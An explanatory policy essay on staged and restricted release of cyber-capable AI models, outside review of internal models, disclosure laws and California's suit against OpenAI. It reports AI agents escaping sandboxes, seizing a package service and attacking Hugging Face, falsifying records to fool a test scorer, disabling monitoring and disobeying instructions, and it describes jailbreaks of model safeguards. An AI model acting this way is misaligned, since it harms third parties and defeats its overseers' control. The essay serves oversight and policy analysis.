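Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent and $125 per million received.

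On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

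### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. This is a different kind of staging, in which everyone gets most of the model's abilities but only a few people get the most dangerous ones.

The timing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. The final tests may have finished that week, since the company had doubled the number of staff on the problem in the month before the launch. But it had not published a test that the safeguards needed to pass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its condition or relaxed it.

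Three days after the release, the US government issued an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says that older models, including some from its competitors, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government does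 not seem to have published its reasoning.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

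The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly, even one that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also shows why the developer and the government need to agree beforehand on what would justify a halt. Anthropic objected that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no company could release a new model. It is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale measures how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first measure.

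### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and companies using the API would get access "in the coming days". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because the model had reached the Critical level. The public version refuses some cybersecurity requests, such as writing code to demonstrate an attack, while Daybreak members can use more of the model's abilities.

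Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the early access was meant to let businesses address their vulnerabilities, but a few days is far too short for that. The vetted organisations keep their fuller access after the public launch, though, so the restriction on cyber functions may help them more than the early start. Paying customers were unhappy about waiting, and TechRadar reports that Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". A company will find it hard to hold a model back for months if a delay of days annoys customers this much.

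When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it also restricted access at first, 9to5Google reported. By then, three of the largest developers had each started a major release with a limited group.

### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing launched, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

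These are mostly companies repairing their own software, with staff they can assign to the work. Repairs went much more slowly for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
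| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic reported some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for them directly. It estimated that its scans had probably already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if all 75 patches came in the 45 days after the launch, fixing 3,900 flaws at that rate would take more than six years. The rate should rise, because many reports were new and some patches probably went uncounted. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

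The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a lower patch rate of about 6 per cent (97 of 1,596 reported flaws). That rate covers flaws of every severity, while the 14 per cent rate (75 of 530) covers only serious ones. The two are probably compatible, since it makes sense for maintainers to repair the worst flaws first. The association also compares the 97 patches with all 10,000 of the programme's serious findings, which is misleading because that total includes flaws that companies found in their own products.

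A patch protects people only after they install it, as the WannaCry attack showed. A joint report by three security organisations, quoted in CyberScoop, warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

Software developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and Anthropic's schedule looks too short by this measure. A flaw reported on 7 April would have reached that limit on 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 came out. But Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to stop people from using it to attack software. If they worked, defenders had until someone else released a similar model without them.

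The early access clearly helped Mozilla and the other companies that could repair their own code. In open-source software, Glasswing found flaws much faster than it produced repairs, leaving a long list that could be dangerous if it leaked. A lead-time programme therefore probably needs to spend at least as much on fixing flaws as on finding them. Anthropic moved in this direction in August, when it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Companies could also have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*.

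### Unequal access

Restricted release lets the developer decide who can defend themselves first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some Glasswing partners sell security products, so early access gives them an advantage over competitors Anthropic didn't select. Anthropic also gets paying customers for a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

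A good argument for starting with large organisations is that when Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A small hospital may gain more from a repaired operating system than from access to a model it has no staff to use. But those updates don't fix software that only the hospital uses, or problems with how its network is set up. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 to Glasswing.

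Adding members makes access fairer but also creates more ways for a model to leak. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, going from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of at least one leak from about 39 to 87 per cent. The developer can limit the damage by keeping the weights to itself and cutting off the outsider's access. It might also give most members only partial access. Since 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals has had three tiers of access, and applicants ask for the one that suits their work.

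*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board would especially help auditors, who might otherwise worry that the developer would exclude them for publishing unflattering results. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body might be the best long-term home for work like Glasswing. But such a board would have to decide quickly, because a head start loses value while members debate whom to admit.

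Nationality also makes access unequal. The June order cut off all foreigners, even a trusted engineer at a European power company. Governments may have reasons to favour their own defenders, but people in other countries maintain much of the software they depend on.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model helps only until someone offers a similar one without restrictions. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

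Models with public weights are the main concern, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Estimates vary on how far they lag behind the best closed models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, also based on older data. In late 2025 Epoch put the average at about 3 months, and around then AISI gave a range of 4 to 8 months.

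If open models lag Mythos Preview by three to eight months from April, they would catch up between July and December 2026. These estimates average over many kinds of test, so an open model could match a closed one at school mathematics while remaining much worse at finding software flaws. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, as American agencies allege, even a public release with good safeguards may shorten the head start it is meant to protect.

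Even a three-month delay can be useful if defenders know what to do with it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in less time than that. But overloaded volunteers, or a factory that can install updates only once a year, need a much longer delay than any single company can promise.

### Staging the release of open weights

A developer that eventually wants to publish a model's weights can first host the model, then let selected customers fine-tune it through an interface, and publish the weights only if these steps go well. Casper and colleagues recommend such steps because they let a developer see unexpected uses before the release becomes irreversible.

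A survey of popular open models found no mention of staged deployment in their documentation. Developers may still have staged their releases without documenting it. Stability AI, for example, hosted Stable Diffusion, one of the surveyed models, before publishing its weights. But if developers don't describe their stages, others can't learn from them.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to give people part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own computers while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. This gives users more control than an ordinary interface does, and the developer can still switch its part off. However, the two sides must communicate for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker might also reconstruct the hidden layers from their outputs, and nobody knows how many layers a developer would have to hide to prevent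 this in a large model.

Another option is to tie the model to specially secured chips. A third is to encrypt it so that it can run only on inputs the developer has prepared, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. For now, hosting the model first is much more practical.

Patient attackers have no reason to reveal their plans to the developer during a hosted stage when they can wait for the weights. The developer therefore has to try some attacks itself. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become. This tests an open model better than checking whether it refuses harmful requests, since users can train the refusals away.

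The Centre for Future Generations wants common standards under which a developer opens a model only as far as it can show is safe. Public AI safety institutes would define which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. A weak model's weights could be published immediately, while a very capable model might remain available only through hosted access indefinitely. Withholding weights would have drawbacks, because public weights let independent researchers study models closely and reduce the power of a few large companies. For example, DeepSeek's publication of R1 allowed safety research on a model close to the best of its time.

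The proposal also depends on wide participation. The centre notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If one developer waits six months and a competitor publishes an equally capable model after two, the remaining four months protect nobody. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-2 when the students at Brown published first. Before taking the last step, a developer should therefore ask how much its weights would add to what people can already download. Delay isn't worth much if they would add very little. If they would add a great deal, the developer needs much stronger evidence than for any earlier stage, because it can't correct a mistake at a later one.

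## Who can check a project that outsiders cannot see?

Staged release lets outsiders look for faults only once the first stage begins. Before then, almost everyone who could notice a fault works for the developer, and most of them want the project to go ahead. The developer can bring in more people to check the project, but any of them might leak information about it.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

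The main argument for secrecy is that a leak can't be undone, whereas a company that has let in too few reviewers can let in more later. Publishing details of safeguards can also weaken them. A description of how a company monitors its agents would help a thief, and perhaps future agents too, if their models learned about it in training.

But secrecy also hides faults from people who might notice them. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers worked with unpublished versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers and found universal jailbreaks, which are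 tricks that get past the safeguards on almost any request. The companies' own staff had presumably already looked for such weaknesses.

Some faults are permanent too, for example if a faulty model corrupts its successor's training and nobody notices. Stix and colleagues also warn that a company whose internal models did most of its research could become very powerful before any government knew.

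Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given fault and a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret. Ten reviewers would have a 65 per cent chance of finding the fault and a 10 per cent chance of a leak. With 20, the figures are 88 and 18 per cent, and with 30 they are 96 and 26 per cent. The third group of ten therefore adds about as much to the chance of a leak as to the chance of finding the fault. The right number of reviewers depends on whether a missed fault or a leak would do more harm, but the first few are worth much more than later ones.

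Reviewers and thieves also want partly different information. To predict the July incident, a reviewer needed to know that OpenAI's sandboxes shared a package service and that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. A competitor couldn't have used either fact to build a better model, but a hacker might have used both, so a company has good reason to share such details with a few trusted reviewers and not the public.

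### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws that mention internal use, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

| Rules | Start | What they require on internal use | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A safety framework that covers internal use, and a summary of the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The public sees the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries |
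| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, with quarterly summaries | The public sees the framework; the state gets the summaries |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | An outside audit of whether the company follows its own safety plan | Depends on the audit rules |
| EU code of practice | In force for companies that sign | A report on each model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models | The EU's AI Office |

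In California, a single adviser reviews the confidential summaries, according to Transformer. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies fought that requirement and the legislature dropped it. Neither the adviser nor the governor can order a company to change its plans. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published framework, but someone has to discover the violation first.

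The Illinois audits should make such violations easier to find. They won't assess whether the plan is any good, so a company with a weak plan could pass. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could specify what the summaries must contain.

Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher whom Transformer quotes, wrote that the Hugging Face incident in July seemingly didn't qualify as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws. In California, for example, the attack didn't cause the harm that a critical safety incident usually has to involve. That harm is either death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage.

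California also treats it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified some records, but mostly to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI reported a case closer to this definition in early October, when it said that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether that case was reportable depends on how a court would read "materially".

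The EU code probably covers more. It asks companies to report serious incidents, including serious cyberattacks involving a model, within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. OpenAI, which has signed the code, might argue that the research model behind most of the attack was never on the European market, but the public model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

OpenAI published its role in the attack the day after discovering it, so a lower reporting threshold would not have brought disclosure much sooner. Reporting rules would have been more useful in May and June, when agents first reached the internet and then took control of the package service. None of the state laws clearly covers warning signs like these. OpenAI was much slower to report that its long-horizon model had disobeyed instructions by publishing a method for a training benchmark. Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks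 passed before the public heard about it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

State governments have since tried to get more information through their general powers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states wanted an account of the incident. It incorrectly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. The mistake matters because rules about releases don't apply to a model that the public never had.

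On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

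According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could easily suggest that they are. Even so, the number is far larger than the handful of incidents most people had heard about.

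Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The events of June help his case, because staff had already found the agents' message board and let the test continue. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI itself reported that the monitors it used elsewhere were not running on these tests, so this allegation may be strong, depending on what the company promised and when.

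The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. The known damage to Hugging Face's customers was small, so the state relies on the harm unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users. It has to persuade a court that this potential harm outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That objection is fair, but it doesn't address the allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

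California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 violations, or $44 million if it counted all of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. Either sum is small for OpenAI, although the state also wants it to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order could matter more, because it would force the company to monitor its tests and run them in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes.

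No court has ruled on any of this yet. In a lawsuit, a court can compel a company to hand over internal documents, which the state can use to check what the company told it. But that can take years, and a judge may keep trade secrets in those documents from the public.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a more routine form of disclosure, in which developers would answer 15 questions about models that do sensitive internal work, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models. The proposal also covers models sold to the public, because a public model can do a lot of damage if it has internal permissions.

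They discuss the costs mainly by category, so the table extends their reasoning to some individual questions.

| Question | What an answer could give away | A safer way to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How is the model related to public ones? | A new training run, long before release | Tell auditors first and publish later |
| How does it score on tests of AI research skills? | The size of the company's lead | Report major updates, or every 90 days |
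| What share of the computing for running models internally goes to internal models? | Research strategy; a rise could provoke competitors | Give a rough figure, or tell only regulators |
| Where do its abilities exceed those of public models? | Which model is most worth stealing | Name the broad area |
| What tasks does it do? | New uses and ways of working | List general types of task |
| How long does it work without human steering? | When nobody is likely to be watching | Say minutes, hours or days |
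| What share of changes to training does a human expert review, and how? | Where a bad change could get through | Publish the share but not the method |
| What safeguards does it have? | Which defences an attacker has to beat | Publish the types but not the settings |
| How has the company tried to defeat them? | Weaknesses that still exist | Give auditors the details |
| How does it score on tests of misalignment and ease of monitoring? | How likely a monitor is to miss something | Publish scores but keep test questions private |
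| Which uses does the company forbid? | Very little | Publish the list |
| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Little, apart from embarrassing gaps | Publish the rules |
| Which bad behaviours does it monitor, and how will it respond? | Which behaviours it doesn't monitor | Publish broad types but not alert levels |
| How does it review its practices? | Unrepaired faults, if it includes audit findings | Publish the schedule |
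| Who has access? | People to bribe or hack | Give approximate numbers and seniority |

If a company won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four of these questions: which behaviours it monitors, how its internal models exceed public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and how many changes to training a human expert reviews. These are sensible priorities for finding faults, but an attacker would especially want some of the answers, so the public versions of those answers would have to be quite vague.

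The researchers want a new report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days. At OpenAI, 82 days passed between the first time agents wrote a file to the package service and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. The whole sequence could have fallen between two 90-day reports unless staff recognised one of the early signs as a significant change. The proposal might not even have covered the July research model, because it applies to models that do sensitive work and this one was taking a test.

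Nobody can check a company's report without seeing the systems it describes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. Honest mistakes may be the bigger problem. For example, an OpenAI manager could have sincerely but mistakenly reported in June that the sandboxes were isolated.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

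Outside reviewers can learn some things about a model by sending it questions and reading its answers. To find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, they may also need to study its internal activity or train it further. Both require some access to the weights, but not a copy of them.

Testers could work in a guarded room on the developer's computers, through the same kind of narrow interface that RAND recommends for a company's own researchers. The developer could also give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the checkpoint they tested, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. If they later obtained the fingerprint of the model in everyday use, they could check whether the two matched.

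Limiting outgoing data would make the weights very hard to steal from such a room, but a reviewer could still remember a training method. The Straits Times reports that companies worry about evaluators taking such information to competitors. A company can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by showing reviewers only the code they need and temporarily barring them from working for a competitor.

METR and Redwood Research tried supervised access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found the flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI escorted them and gave them devices that never left the building. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose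 those redactions independently. The exercise therefore helped OpenAI repair its monitoring more than it helped outsiders judge it.

Reviewers who test a model on their own premises create another place it could escape from. Besides Irregular's misconfigured test, OpenAI describes an incident at AISI, which had deliberately given agents internet access so they could find their own tools. Testing at the developer's site avoids the need for a second sandbox, but reviewers then have to rely on the developer's sandbox.

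The findings from a single visit soon go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of agents operating beyond their developers' control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the month to 16 March, and OpenAI's agents wrote their first file to the package service 35 days after that period ended. The report could not have covered this, which is a good reason to keep reviewers inside a company for longer.

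### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

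On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger promise.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
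| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, subject to redactions |
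| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, in OpenAI's words | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of monitoring but have not agreed on its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

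These arrangements give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report something about a manager would probably not use this channel.

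OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But it can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired make much the same criticism. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

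The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot, at least for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers should at least be able to tell where something is missing.

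Press accounts of the agreements don't say whether OpenAI pays the assessors. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power that Apollo and Transluce need. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

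None of the announced roles includes the power to stop a training run. If Apollo decided that a run was dangerous, it could warn OpenAI's staff and eventually publish a report, but OpenAI would decide whether to continue. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Illinois will require audits of this in 2028.

Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can describe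 what it removed and say whether it agrees with the redactions.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It says that it has published assessments of other models independently of their developers, so an evaluator's independence can depend on whose model it is testing.

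Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison fits the inspectors' access but leaves out the source of their authority. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. Banks do pay fees to some of their regulators, which suggests that payment is less of a problem when the company can't hire or dismiss the inspector.

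Even with full access, six people can't read everything that thousands of agents produce. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the AI agents he used to analyse the records often missed key details or were overconfident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. This is true simply because there are too few outsiders to read everything, but they can still be allowed to choose what they look at.

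METR works with several companies, so it can compare them, but a leak from METR would also do more damage. If its methods miss a certain kind of fault, that fault could go unnoticed at every company it visits. Using more evaluators with different methods would reduce this risk, but it would also give more people access.

### A closed government programme

Some people would rather have a government do the most dangerous work in a classified programme. A company probably can't meet RAND's highest security level without a state's help. A government can vet staff more thoroughly and prosecute people who leak. A programme with no customers also has less reason to rush a model out, and if it replaced several competing companies, it would end the race between them. Stix and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement, in which companies tell the government about their internal models and get help with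 security and energy in return.

Most of the checks described above would disappear in such a programme. State laws such as SB 53 generally can't bind the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An employee who told an outside evaluator about a fault could go to prison. The race might continue between countries, with each knowing even less about the other's progress. The government would also control a very powerful technology that few voters or legislators knew about, which would increase the political danger that Stix and colleagues describe.

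Secret programmes can hide serious accidents. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant, and the authorities evacuated about 10,000 people from the surrounding area. The Soviet government didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

Inspectors could check a closed programme, as long as they didn't work for the people running it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because of that conflict. An AI programme could have inspectors with security clearances who belonged to a separate agency, reported to legislators and had the power to stop a run. But many of the people best able to do this now work for AI companies or small evaluators such as METR, so a government would need to start clearing them well before it had a model for them to inspect.
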